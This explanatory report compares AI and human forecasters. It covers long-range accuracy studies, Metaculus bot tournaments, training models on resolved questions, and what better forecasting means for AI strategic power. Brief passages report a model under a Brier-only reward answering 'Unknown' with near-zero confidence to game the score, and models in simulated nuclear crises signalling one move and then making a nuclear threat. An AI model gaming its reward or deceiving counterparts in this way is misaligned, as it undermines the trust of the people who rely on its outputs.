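| Other forecasters | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Always giving the average rate | about 0.077 | 0.128 |
| Increase in score per additional year | 0.002 | 0.005 |

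People did have some skill at these distances. Experts on nuclear proliferation did much better than other forecasters, mainly by telling likely cases from unlikely ones more accurately. Experts on borders and secession had no advantage, and accuracy on those questions fell more than twice as fast with time as it did on proliferation questions. At 25 years, both groups scored about 0.15 on borders. A forecaster who knew that 23% of the borders would change and gave that figure every time would have scored 0.174.

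Tetlock and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from this. They deliberately chose quantities that change slowly, during what turned out to be a calm period, and they gave people only about a minute per country. Only four of the 13 people in the 1988 group counted as proliferation experts. The scale had steps of 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero.

The ranking can also depend on a single event. In 1997, the proliferation experts gave an average 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If someone had used one in that decade, the experts' average Brier score on the 10-year and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73.

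None of these people were superforecasters, since the Good Judgment Project did not start identifying them until after 2011. Superforecasters' accuracy at 10 or 25 years is therefore unknown, and so is the standard an AI system would have to meet. On nuclear proliferation, specialist knowledge improved accuracy, and language models are trained on a great deal of specialist literature, so the results give no particular reason to expect AI to do badly on such questions.

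### A million forecasts from markets and platforms

A much larger study appeared in the journal *PNAS* in October 2026. Researchers led by Michael Gilead analyzed 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering 12 subjects over a decade (Blizovsky, 2026, *Study from Tel Aviv University*, in Hebrew). The forecasts had horizons "ranging from hours to years", according to the study's abstract, reproduced in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026). Overall, the forecasts were well calibrated.

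The preprint *The knowability of the future* adds that the forecasts were already well calibrated early on, when information was scarce. It concludes that people may be able to know more about the future, and sooner, than is often assumed.

Decker objects that calibration is a weak standard, since a forecaster like Anna can meet it without telling likely events from unlikely ones. Forecasters can likewise be well calibrated about distant events with very little foresight. A crowd that knows how often governments fall within five years, but not which ones will, can be perfectly calibrated by giving every government the same probability.

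The study also covers only questions that have resolved, which limits the length of the horizons included. Its data span ten years, so they include no questions that took longer than that to resolve and probably few that took nearly as long.

Calibration varied by subject. Blizovsky reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for elections. An AI system that copied these crowds would make the same errors.

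### Why the gap might shrink with distance

Some things are unpredictable at a given horizon, no matter who is forecasting. In *The Knowable Future*, Catt (2026) proposes measuring how much information a data series' past contains about its future at each horizon before choosing a forecasting method. Once the past contains no such information, no forecaster can do better than the base rate. Catt's method is for statistical series, but the same limit must apply to wars and elections.

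Two well-calibrated forecasters' Brier scores differ only by the difference in their discrimination. Suppose that for forecasts made a month ahead, a superforecaster's discrimination is 0.10 and an AI system's is 0.08, and that both values are half as large for forecasts made two years ahead. The gap in their Brier scores then falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but the AI still has 80% of the superforecaster's discrimination, so its relative position is unchanged.

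Detecting the smaller gap would also take about four times as many questions, if scores varied equally at both horizons. Researchers have far fewer long-range questions, so a statistical tie at five years would be weak evidence of equal skill.

A question's difficulty also depends on things other than its horizon. Whether a stock will rise next week is close to a coin toss, while almost anyone can forecast that Norway won't build a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. A fair test of the effect of horizon has to compare people and AI on the same questions at each horizon. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for superforecasters and the leading AI systems of 2026.

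### When AI and human forecasters missed AI progress

Progress in AI is the subject on which forecasters have most clearly failed. Alexander calls it an anomaly, because methods that work well in other fields seem to break down there. In summer 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a prize of a million dollars. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, as Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*

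This miss was part of a pattern. On its own it would prove little, since one in twenty events with a 5% chance should happen. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

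Todd was more bullish than most but also forecast too low, predicting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI models reached 94% by September.

These misses are correlated. If AI advances faster than expected, benchmark scores, revenue and mathematical discoveries will all exceed forecasts, just as a national swing can decide several Senate races. The misses in Todd's 18 months may therefore reflect only one or two separate mistakes. Alexander writes that forecasters have made the same kind of error every year, which is harder to explain as bad luck, but adds that some experts don't think there is a problem.

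The length of the horizon does not explain the Millennium Problem forecast. The question covered about half a year at most, and the solution came within about three months. The same kinds of forecasters do well on other subjects over horizons at least as long.

A better explanation is that the forecast relied on a misleading base rate, drawn from a single solved problem. The seven problems date from 2000, and in the next 26 years mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. At that rate, the chance of another solution is about 4% in a year, or 2% in half a year. A forecast of 5% looks like this base rate with a little added for AI. But the base rate describes human mathematicians, so it is almost no help in predicting what a system that can put thousands of agents to work on one problem will do.

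FrontierMath is different because there were plenty of past scores to extrapolate from. Progress sped up, and Todd's forecast did not allow for it. An error in the growth rate makes a forecast less accurate the further ahead it looks. If a forecaster expects a quantity to double every 12 months and it actually doubles every 8, the forecast is 16% too low after half a year and 50% too low after two years. Long horizons therefore make forecasts of AI progress worse by compounding an initial mistake about the trend.

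Extrapolation has worked at least once. Bastani and colleagues used past ForecastBench scores to project when AI systems would reach parity. The Forecasting Research Institute announced parity four months before the projected date, which was within the projection's stated uncertainty.

Past experience with technology could also have misled forecasters. The *PNAS* study found that crowds usually overestimate the chance of technological events. A forecaster who had learned to discount exciting predictions would have been right about most technologies but would have underestimated AI.

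So far the evidence does not show AI forecasters doing worse than people at predicting AI progress. On the Millennium Problem question, both gave about the same probability. If the errors in forecasting AI progress continue, however, they will affect long-range forecasts on many other subjects, because anyone forecasting employment or economic growth in 2031 has to assume something about how capable AI will be by then.

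### Testing long-range forecasts without waiting

A five-year question put to a model in December 2026 will resolve in December 2031, too late to help anyone decide whether to rely on that model, which will be long obsolete. The leading models in ForecastBench's first round included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their three-year forecasts don't resolve until July 2027.

These late results can show whether the old models' deficit against superforecasters grew as the horizon lengthened from one week to three years, because both groups answered the same questions at the same time. They can't rank current models. But if the deficit turned out to be similar at every horizon for several generations of models, it would be more reasonable to assume the same of the next generation.

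The same problem is more serious for forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that none of these forecasts has resolved, so nobody can check whether the forecasters are well calibrated. Between two surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116.

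Researchers can use such revisions as a partial test of forecasts before the event happens. Forecasters who expect to bring their date forward next year should do so now, so good forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. A single change can be a sensible response to surprising news, but a long series of changes in the same direction suggests that the forecasters are reacting too slowly.

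Backtests offer a quicker check, but only over moderate horizons. GPT-5.1's training data end in September 2024, so by late 2026 researchers could give it a news archive from September 2024 and ask about events two years later. They would have to guard against leaked answers, and the model would be about a year old. A ten-year backtest would need a model trained only on text written through 2016. No model like today's existed then, so researchers would have to train a new one.

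In simulated worlds, researchers can score long-range forecasts at once. In ForecastBench-Sim, for example, a model can forecast the state of a game 210 turns ahead. Results from the same game give some reason to worry about long horizons, since stronger models forecast extreme outcomes better than weaker ones at the nearest point but worse at the farthest.

Researchers can also break a distant question into a chain of nearer ones. To forecast whether a country will test a nuclear weapon within five years, a system might estimate the chance that it leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty next year, then the chance that it enriches enough uranium if it has left, and so on. The early questions resolve soon, and multiplying the probabilities gives the long-range forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones toward AGI.

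Small errors multiply too. If a test requires four steps, each with a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of a test is 0.7⁴, or 24%. A system that gives 80% at each step arrives at 41%. Overstating one step by 10 percentage points worsens the expected Brier score for that step by only 0.01, which is hard to detect without many questions. A good record on individual steps therefore doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the final outcome. Multiplying the steps also leaves out other routes to the same outcome, such as buying a finished weapon.

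For a risk that recurs, the calculation is different. If the chance of an event is f in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

A constant 10% risk every five years compounds to 41% over 25 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave an event at least a 10% chance in the first five years usually gave lower probabilities for later horizons than this formula implies. They may sometimes have had good reason to do so, since the risk may not be constant, but the researchers doubt that this was the case between 1997 and 2022. An AI system could apply the formula exactly, but a model asked each question separately often gives contradictory forecasts.

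## Which improvements raised AI forecasting scores, and what they show about the cause

Each of the three explanations implies a different remedy. If models lacked information, better search should raise their scores most. If they reasoned badly about causes, more time to think should help. If they mainly gave the wrong probabilities, training with a scoring rule should produce most of the improvement. Developers have now tried all three remedies. The results are indirect evidence about the gap with people, because a remedy that helps AI might have helped superforecasters just as much.

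### Longer reasoning about the same news

In Spring 2026, Metaculus entered each of eight models in its bot tournament as two bots. Both used the same prompt, but one had a setting that makes the model reason for longer before answering. The bot that reasoned for longer scored higher in all eight pairs. With GPT-5.1, it averaged 11.3 peer points per question, against 4.6 for the other bot. The gains were smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (8.9 against 6.2) and GPT-5.2 (8.6 against 6.5).

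If the setting made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 1 in 256. The pairs all answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent, but luck is still an unlikely explanation.

The bots in these three pairs got their news from the same service, so a difference in information can't easily explain the gain. The longer-reasoning bots made better use of the information they had. Peer scores don't show whether these bots understood the events better or only chose more sensible probabilities. In Nel's study of Kalshi questions, extended reasoning made calibration worse, which hints that the gain here came from better understanding. But that study used older models and different questions.

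### Why the choice of search tool seemed not to matter

Eleven more Metaculus bots ran DeepSeek-R1 but researched questions in different ways. The bot using Perplexity's search averaged 3.5 points per question, and the one using the news service AskNews averaged 3.2. Metaculus concluded, as it had in earlier seasons, that no search provider was clearly better than another.

One of the eleven did no research. The AskNews bot beat it, but their 95% intervals overlapped, so this test can't clearly separate some research from none and is too weak to rank search services. Other tests show that search has a large effect. According to *Automated Oracle*, a review of forecasting agents, Bridgewater's system had a Brier score of 0.100 on live markets with search and 0.361 without it. The second score is much worse than always answering 50%, so without news the system must often have been confidently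 wrong.

When Metaculus asked bot makers what others should learn from their experience, a common answer was that research quality is a bottleneck. This is compatible with the search results if most search services find the same major news stories. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that giving models news excerpts improved accuracy by 9% to 18%, but the gains leveled off after about five excerpts. Further improvement would then depend on what a bot does after its first search. For example, GreeneiBot2, which won the Spring tournament, takes screenshots of web pages linked in the resolution criteria and has a model read them.

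Some bot makers also worry more about false facts than missing ones. *Better AI Fact Finding Through Model Choice*, a post by one of them, argues that AI forecasters' reasoning is generally fine and that their major weakness is inventing facts. Giving them more news wouldn't necessarily fix that, but checking each fact against its source might.

### The bot-maker surveys

Metaculus also asks bot makers how their systems work and compares the answers with tournament scores. For Spring 2026, it tested 33 features for correlation with scores, using up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. Four features had p-values below 0.05: using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (correlation 0.42), checking similar questions or markets (0.34), extracting text from web pages (0.33) and spending more hours on development (0.32).

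None of the four remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The strongest, the use of GPT-5.4, had an adjusted p-value of 0.24.

In the Fall 2025 survey of 39 developers, Metaculus found that design choices mattered much more once everyone used leading models. But most of the practices that seemed to help that season had little or no correlation with scores the following spring, which is a further reason for caution.

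| Feature | Correlation, Fall 2025 | Correlation, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Careful calculation of base rates | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Limits on extreme probabilities | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| More development time | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The surveys covered different groups and measured performance slightly differently, so some change was to be expected. They are more useful for suggesting experiments than as evidence for any of the three explanations. Even a real benefit from checking similar markets would be hard to interpret, because the bot may be relying on human judgment.

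### Averages of several forecasts

In Spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots did better than the top bot alone. They all scored about the same, though a team of four scored highest. Performance declined as teams grew beyond ten, then leveled off at around 50 bots. Averaging adds little after the first few members, and each new bot is weaker than the ones before it.

Errors shared across runs also limit how much averaging can help. Liptay and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 questions that had been difficult for another model. On 89 of the questions, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Averaging could have changed which side the forecast was on only for the 75 questions where the runs split.

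Liptay and colleagues' figures suggest that the success of averaging does not support the calibration explanation. The average of four agents had a Brier score of 0.125, compared with 0.130 for the best of them. Its calibration error was slightly higher than the best agent's (0.007 against 0.005). The improvement came from discrimination, which rose from 0.075 to 0.081. The agents had probably found different evidence or noticed different things in it.

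### Simple bots and elaborate harnesses

The best of Metaculus's own simple bots placed fourth, sixth, first and second in the first four seasons. After the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the harness. The best simple bot then fell to 14th of 134 in Fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in Spring 2026.

The clearest comparison comes from Fall 2025, when the top five bots with elaborate harnesses used GPT-5 and Metaculus also had a simple GPT-5 bot. They beat the simple bot by 5 to 11 peer points per question. The best models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimated that a good harness was worth about nine months of model progress. This estimate is probably somewhat too high, because the top five of many bots likely owed part of their scores to luck.

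The Spring comparison is harder to interpret because survey respondents could switch models during the season, while Metaculus's bots stayed the same throughout. Nine of the ten highest-placed respondents used GPT-5.4, so part of their lead may come from the newer model.

Comparing the simple bots gives a rough estimate of how much newer models contributed on their own. The o3 bot that placed second in 2025 had a counterpart in Spring 2026 with nearly the same prompt, which averaged 8.5 points, while the best simple bot averaged 11.3. A newer model in the same harness therefore added about three points per question, though the intervals around both scores are wide. Over the same period, the bot team's deficit against the Pros shrank by nearly 19 points. Differences in peer scores are on almost the same scale as head-to-head scores, so newer models in simple harnesses can explain only a small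 part of that change. Better harnesses probably explain much of the rest, although easier questions and luck may have contributed. Newer models may also be better at using a complex harness.

A good harness also prevents software failures, which caused some of what looked like poor forecasting. One developer's bot lost 80 points on a single question because of an error in units, and about 150 more by missing ten questions. Other bots have mistaken open questions for resolved ones and so submitted near-certain forecasts.

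### Research and judgment in FutureSearch's study

Harnesses combine search, reasoning and averaging, so their success doesn't show which of these was limiting the scores. Liptay and colleagues tried to separate research from judgment. They work at FutureSearch, which sells forecasts and would benefit from evidence that agents like its own do well.

When each of the 1,417 questions was written, in October 2025, the researchers saved about 10,000 web pages for it, and an agent could search and read only those pages. In one test, each model did its own research in up to ten rounds of searching and reading. In the other, it couldn't search and instead received a summary of research from an earlier study. The table gives Brier scores.

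| Model | Own research | Same summaries for all |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 (1,300 questions) | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini was better when both had the same summaries. This suggests that Opus led because of its research rather than its judgment. With the summaries, Opus's discrimination fell by 0.012 and its calibration error rose by 0.010. Calibration therefore depended partly on the evidence, which means the three explanations overlap. But an agent that does its own research also has more opportunities to think, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of information.

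Better judgment also improved scores. A longer prompt with forecasting advice improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129 with the same summaries. The previous version of Gemini scored 0.138 with the longer prompt and the same summaries. The longer prompt made no difference for Opus, which was doing its own research.

FutureSearch's stronger system, which led Opus by 0.011, seems to consider more often how its forecasts might turn out wrong. Gemini ranked ten features of each written forecast by prominence, and this one was in the top three in 38% of the stronger system's forecasts but only 10% of Opus's. That suggests a difference in judgment, which fits the view that judgment still matters. But the stronger system's explanations also followed a different format, and nobody tested whether adding a step to consider possible errors would make Opus more accurate.

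### How training on resolved questions works

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Chandak and colleagues used this method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

To create training questions, the researchers had one language model read about 248,000 news articles and write up to three questions from each, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by July 17, 2025. A second model discarded questions that were unclear or that the article didn't answer, kept at most one per article, and removed hints of the answer. This last step was needed because more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. About 52,000 of the original 745,000 questions remained. In an early test, training on unfiltered questions made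 the forecasting model's predictions worse.

The model then received a question with up to five news excerpts, all from at least a month before the outcome. It answered eight times, each time giving one name or phrase and the probability q that this answer was right. A program compared every answer with the real outcome and calculated a version of the Brier score in which higher is better:

correct answer: 1 − (1 − q)²

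wrong answer: −q²

Finally, the training program made the model more likely to produce the reasoning that led to above-average answers and less likely to produce the reasoning that led to the others. It repeated this over all the questions several times.

When Chandak and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers, its calibration got worse. Using only the Brier score led it to answer "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of attempts. If the model's best guess has a 10% chance of being right, stating that guess with 10% confidence earns an expected reward of only 0.01, hardly more than the zero for "Unknown" at 0%. The researchers therefore added one point for a correct answer, which raises the expected reward to 0.11. The bonus doesn't depend on the probability the model states, so the model still does best by stating the probability it believes. "Unknown" answers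 fell to about 4% of attempts.

*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 post by Mantic and the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a similar method for yes-or-no questions. The training used about 10,000 questions and a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b. Mantic's research agents gathered the evidence in advance. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen and gave each a weight, and a program used these to calculate the chance that it would happen before the deadline. The reward was the ordinary Brier score.

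### Gains in accuracy

Chandak and colleagues' final model answered more of 302 new questions correctly than Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times its size, but fewer than other large models. In a smaller experiment with 20,000 questions, training raised the share of correct answers from 19.3% to 22.4%.

Thinking Machines reports a score that combines accuracy and calibration, on which always answering 50% would earn 0 and perfect foresight would earn 100. Training raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro. Without Mantic's research and the scenario tool, training added three points instead of seven, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model scored with them. This result favors the information explanation, although the tool may account for part of the effect.

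The test questions came from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions ran from August 2024 to December 2025, so research for the later training questions could have mentioned events that settled the test questions. The post describes no safeguard against this.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided that overlap by training a model on events up to February 2026 and testing it on events from March to May. It also trained the model to do its own searching, and the model's share of correct answers rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. A version trained on supplied articles, as in Chandak and colleagues' method, reached only 42.8%. That version searched and read less than the untrained model, which suggests that training on supplied evidence can weaken a model's research.

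No one has shown that training helps AI compete with the best human forecasters. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the model Chandak and colleagues trained remains untested in expert tournaments. Mantic placed high in the 2025 Metaculus Cups using models without this training, so the training can't explain that part of AI's progress.

### Gains in calibration

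Calibration often improved more clearly than accuracy. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on resolved questions. According to Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, it was about as accurate as OpenAI's o1 and had half the calibration error. Chandak and colleagues' model also became better calibrated on science and general-knowledge tests unrelated to forecasting. It is less clear whether its forecasts became more consistent, because the main text of their paper reports reductions of 44% and 19% on two measures of contradiction, while the detailed results give 15% and 4%.

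Afifi and colleagues' own experiment shows how little calibration can achieve by itself. Training reduced their model's average calibration gap from 18.5 to 12.8 percentage points, and the model finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, with a Brier score of 0.254 to Opus's 0.256. But neither beat the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%, and both were well behind the market's 0.189.

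The trained model also searched less, which Afifi and colleagues regard as discipline. One of their examples raises doubts about this. In June 2026, the model was asked whether President Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. It searched for Trump's position in the 2024 campaign, and the leak filter blocked the pages it tried to open. It answered 20%, and no meeting took place, so it earned a good score of 0.04 despite using badly outdated information.

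Training can also cause poor calibration. In a common version of reinforcement learning, the program divides each attempt's advantage over the average by the spread of rewards among the attempts. Ye, Zhang and colleagues show that this changes which probability the model learns to give. With many attempts, it learns as if each outcome k had a probability proportional to

q(k) / σ(k),

where q(k) is the true probability of the outcome and σ(k) is the spread of rewards if it happens. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster around 70%. Under the Brier score, the spread is smaller if the event happens than if it doesn't, in a ratio of 0.3 to 0.7. The formula then gives a target of about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, it gives more than 90%, so the model becomes steadily more overconfident.

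In Ye, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the division improved the Brier score, mostly through better calibration. It did not significantly change how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct. Chandak and colleagues and Thinking Machines also leave out the division. Some of the overconfidence in AI forecasts may therefore come from the training method, though nobody has shown that this affected the commercial models that trailed superforecasters.

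### Swapping the evidence between two models

Ye, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training had improved their model's research or its judgment. They saved the articles the model found before training and those it found after, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. The table gives Brier scores for questions with several possible answers. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771 on these questions.

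| Forecaster | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained model | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every forecaster scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training than with those found before it. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. Better judgment therefore contributed roughly four times as much to the improvement as better research did.

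Information still mattered. Articles of either kind improved every forecaster's score by at least 0.099, far more than training did. But once a model had a reasonable set of articles, it could gain more by using them well than by finding slightly better ones. That may also be why Metaculus found so little difference between search services.

Judgment here includes reasoning about the evidence and choosing a probability. More than half of the trained model's advantage, about 0.035, was present even when neither model had any articles. That part must come from better starting estimates or more sensible levels of confidence, since it can't come from better reading of the news.

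## What better forecasting would mean for the strategic capabilities of AI

If these gains continue, AI systems may forecast world events better than any person. People who expect this still disagree about how much power it would give the systems or their owners.

Strategic capability is the ability to choose actions that achieve an aim while other agents pursue their own. Suppose an airline is considering cutting fares on one route. It will gain $10 million if its only rival leaves fares alone and lose $6 million if the rival cuts them too. An analyst who puts the chance of a matching cut at 40% expects a gain of $3.6 million and recommends going ahead. If the chance is really 70%, the airline should expect to lose $1.2 million, and a better forecast would have led the analyst to advise against the cut.

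In general, a strategist compares possible actions by

expected value of a = Σ P(o|do(a)) · U(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. P(o|do(a)) is the chance of an outcome if the strategist takes action a, and U(o) is how much the strategist values that outcome. Forecasting supplies the probabilities, both for outside events, such as a jump in fuel prices, and for other agents' responses. To act on the forecasts, the airline also needs aircraft, landing slots, enough cash to survive a fare war and a manager with the authority to change prices.

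### Forecasting as a sign of general planning ability

Bastani and colleagues call forecasting a "valuable proxy for general intelligence" because it combines gathering data, reasoning about causes and thinking in probabilities. Planning requires the same skills, so an AI system that forecasts very well might also be good at outmaneuvering people.

Business scholars connect foresight to winning more directly. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, point out that many theories of strategy attribute unusually high profits to being better than competitors at predicting what will become valuable. Luck can produce such profits too, but of the two, a firm can improve only its foresight.

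The comparison between AI and people used 30 US technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarized each project in about 500 words, leaving out its name and the amount raised so far. About 20 models then compared every pair of projects in both orders, for 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons per model, and predicted which project would raise more money.

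The human forecasters were 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. Everyone finished by November 2, 2025, while the projects were still raising money. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no better than chance. The last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's top five projects with the money raised by the actual top five.

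| Forecaster | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of top-five money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

Gemini's lead over the combined managers is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and the comparison favors AI, because picking the best of 20 models leaves more room for luck than picking the best of three people. Most versions of GPT-5 also scored between 0.67 and 0.71, but they ranked the projects so similarly that they hardly count as separate confirmations. In a second test with 26 other projects, the models' correlations were somewhat lower, and no people took part.

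The last column matters most to an investor, and on that measure the managers did as well as the leading models. The five most successful projects raised about 88% of the total money, and the largest alone raised about 36%, so a forecaster could rank most projects badly and still do well by spotting one or two big successes.

The study offers modest support for the view that forecasting reflects general ability. Of three AI benchmarks, only Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, was significantly related to the models' accuracy. But that analysis covered only 19 models, many of them closely related. None of the human forecasters were superforecasters, and Kickstarter's backers did not react to anyone's forecast. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that future work study contests in which competitors react.

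### Predicting an opponent

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises and predicted each other's next action. The game placed each action on an escalation scale, with all-out nuclear war at 1,000. Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

The models were often accurate, but could be "catastrophically wrong when it mattered most". In one game between Claude and GPT-5.2, a player signaled a move worth 175 points and then made a nuclear threat worth 850. An opponent who believed the signal would have been wrong by 675 points. One such error may decide a crisis but hardly change the average error over many turns.

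A more accurate forecast can even lead to a worse decision. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) uses a simple game in which two players each choose 0 or 1. One player, the seeker, wins a point if the choices match and loses a point if they differ. The seeker should therefore choose 1 whenever the opponent is more likely than not to choose 1. Suppose the opponent does so 60% of the time:

| Seeker's forecast of a 1 | Error in percentage points | Seeker's choice | Average points per round |
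|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 48% | 12 | 0 | −0.2 |

The 48% forecast has the better expected Brier score, but it leads to the wrong decision because it falls on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Accuracy is most valuable to a strategist near that threshold, where a different forecast would change the decision.

The study also separates recorded games, where changing a forecast has no effect on later rounds, from live ones, where the model's choices affect how the opponent plays next. ForecastBench and the Metaculus matches resemble the recorded games, while strategy resembles the live ones. If both players in the matching game predict each other equally well, each does best by choosing at random, and neither gains anything from forecasting. The advantage comes from forecasting better than the opponent, so it shrinks when the opponent buys a similar system.

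A model also has to act on what it predicts. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) attributes failures to broken links between a model's observations, beliefs and actions. Forecasting scores measure only the link between observations and beliefs.

*GENSTRAT* (2026) ranks ten models by their success in six strategic games. One is a contract negotiation in which each side has private information about what the terms are worth to it. Higher-ranked models tended to claim more of each deal's value, with a rank correlation of 0.82. With one exception, only the five lower-ranked models accepted deals that were worse for them than walking away.

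This ranking agreed less closely with a leaderboard of general capability than with the benchmark's own overall order. Strategic skill therefore seems partly separate from general ability, which makes it risky to infer one from the other. No study appears to have tested directly whether forecasting skill predicts strategic skill, by giving the same AI systems a forecasting benchmark and a set of strategic games. Such a study would also have to compare models of similar general ability, since stronger models may do better at both.

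### Profits from prediction markets

Forecasting skill should be easiest to turn into power in financial markets, where a trader needs little besides a good forecast and some money. In the July post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reports that a founder of Preseen claimed its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. Alexander believes both claims, but the companies are the only source for them.

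Survivorship bias could explain the stock-market claim. Suppose 100 trading startups have no skill, and their returns relative to the market vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. About five of them will beat the market by 25 points or more in a given year, and only those five will talk about their results at conferences.

The Kalshi claim is harder to explain this way. If every bet is fair, a gambler who starts with $35 will still have $35 on average, whatever the strategy, so the chance of reaching $2 million is at most 35 in 2,000,000, or about 1 in 57,000. Luck alone would be a plausible explanation only if there had been tens of thousands of similar attempts.

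A small advantage, repeated often, could produce $2 million. A gambler who wins 55% of even-money bets and stakes 10% of current wealth on each will typically grow that wealth by about 0.5% per bet and reach $2 million after about 2,200 bets, or ten a day for seven months. Alexander notes that AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, more than a person could research. But this calculation ignores fees, and near the end each bet would be well over $100,000, more than many markets can absorb. Skill could therefore plausibly explain the claimed result, but only trading records could confirm it.

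Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that the system forecasts better than top humans, because speed may have mattered more than accuracy. Dan Schwarz, FutureSearch's chief executive, also distinguishes forecasting skill from trading profit in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Conversely, GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market in 2025, but bets based on its forecasts lost money.

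Preseen has one public result in finance. Its bot beat every human in Metaculus's Market Pulse tournament, which has only financial questions. Alexander's best guess in July was that bots were very slightly better than top humans in finance and very slightly worse at everything else.

Trading profits are also self-limiting. The Preseen founder said the AI could not multiply its money by the same factor again, because it had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Csaszar and colleagues expect that in business, too, good forecasts will stop being an advantage once every firm can buy them, and that the advantage will move to firms with private data, better questions or an organization that can act quickly.

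### The argument that human forecasters are already near the limit

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI can ever gain much of an advantage from geopolitical forecasting. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they argue that forecasts of geopolitical events have a high "irreducible error", which even the best possible forecaster could not eliminate because the events are partly random. They believe trained people are already close to that limit, and therefore predict that "AI will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

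A tie between AI and the best human forecasters fits this prediction, since only a large AI lead would contradict it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. It is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified. According to Wilson, the Pros were still 0.26 points ahead of the best bots in Summer 2026, and no AI has had a lead close to the Pros' 20-point lead in 2025.

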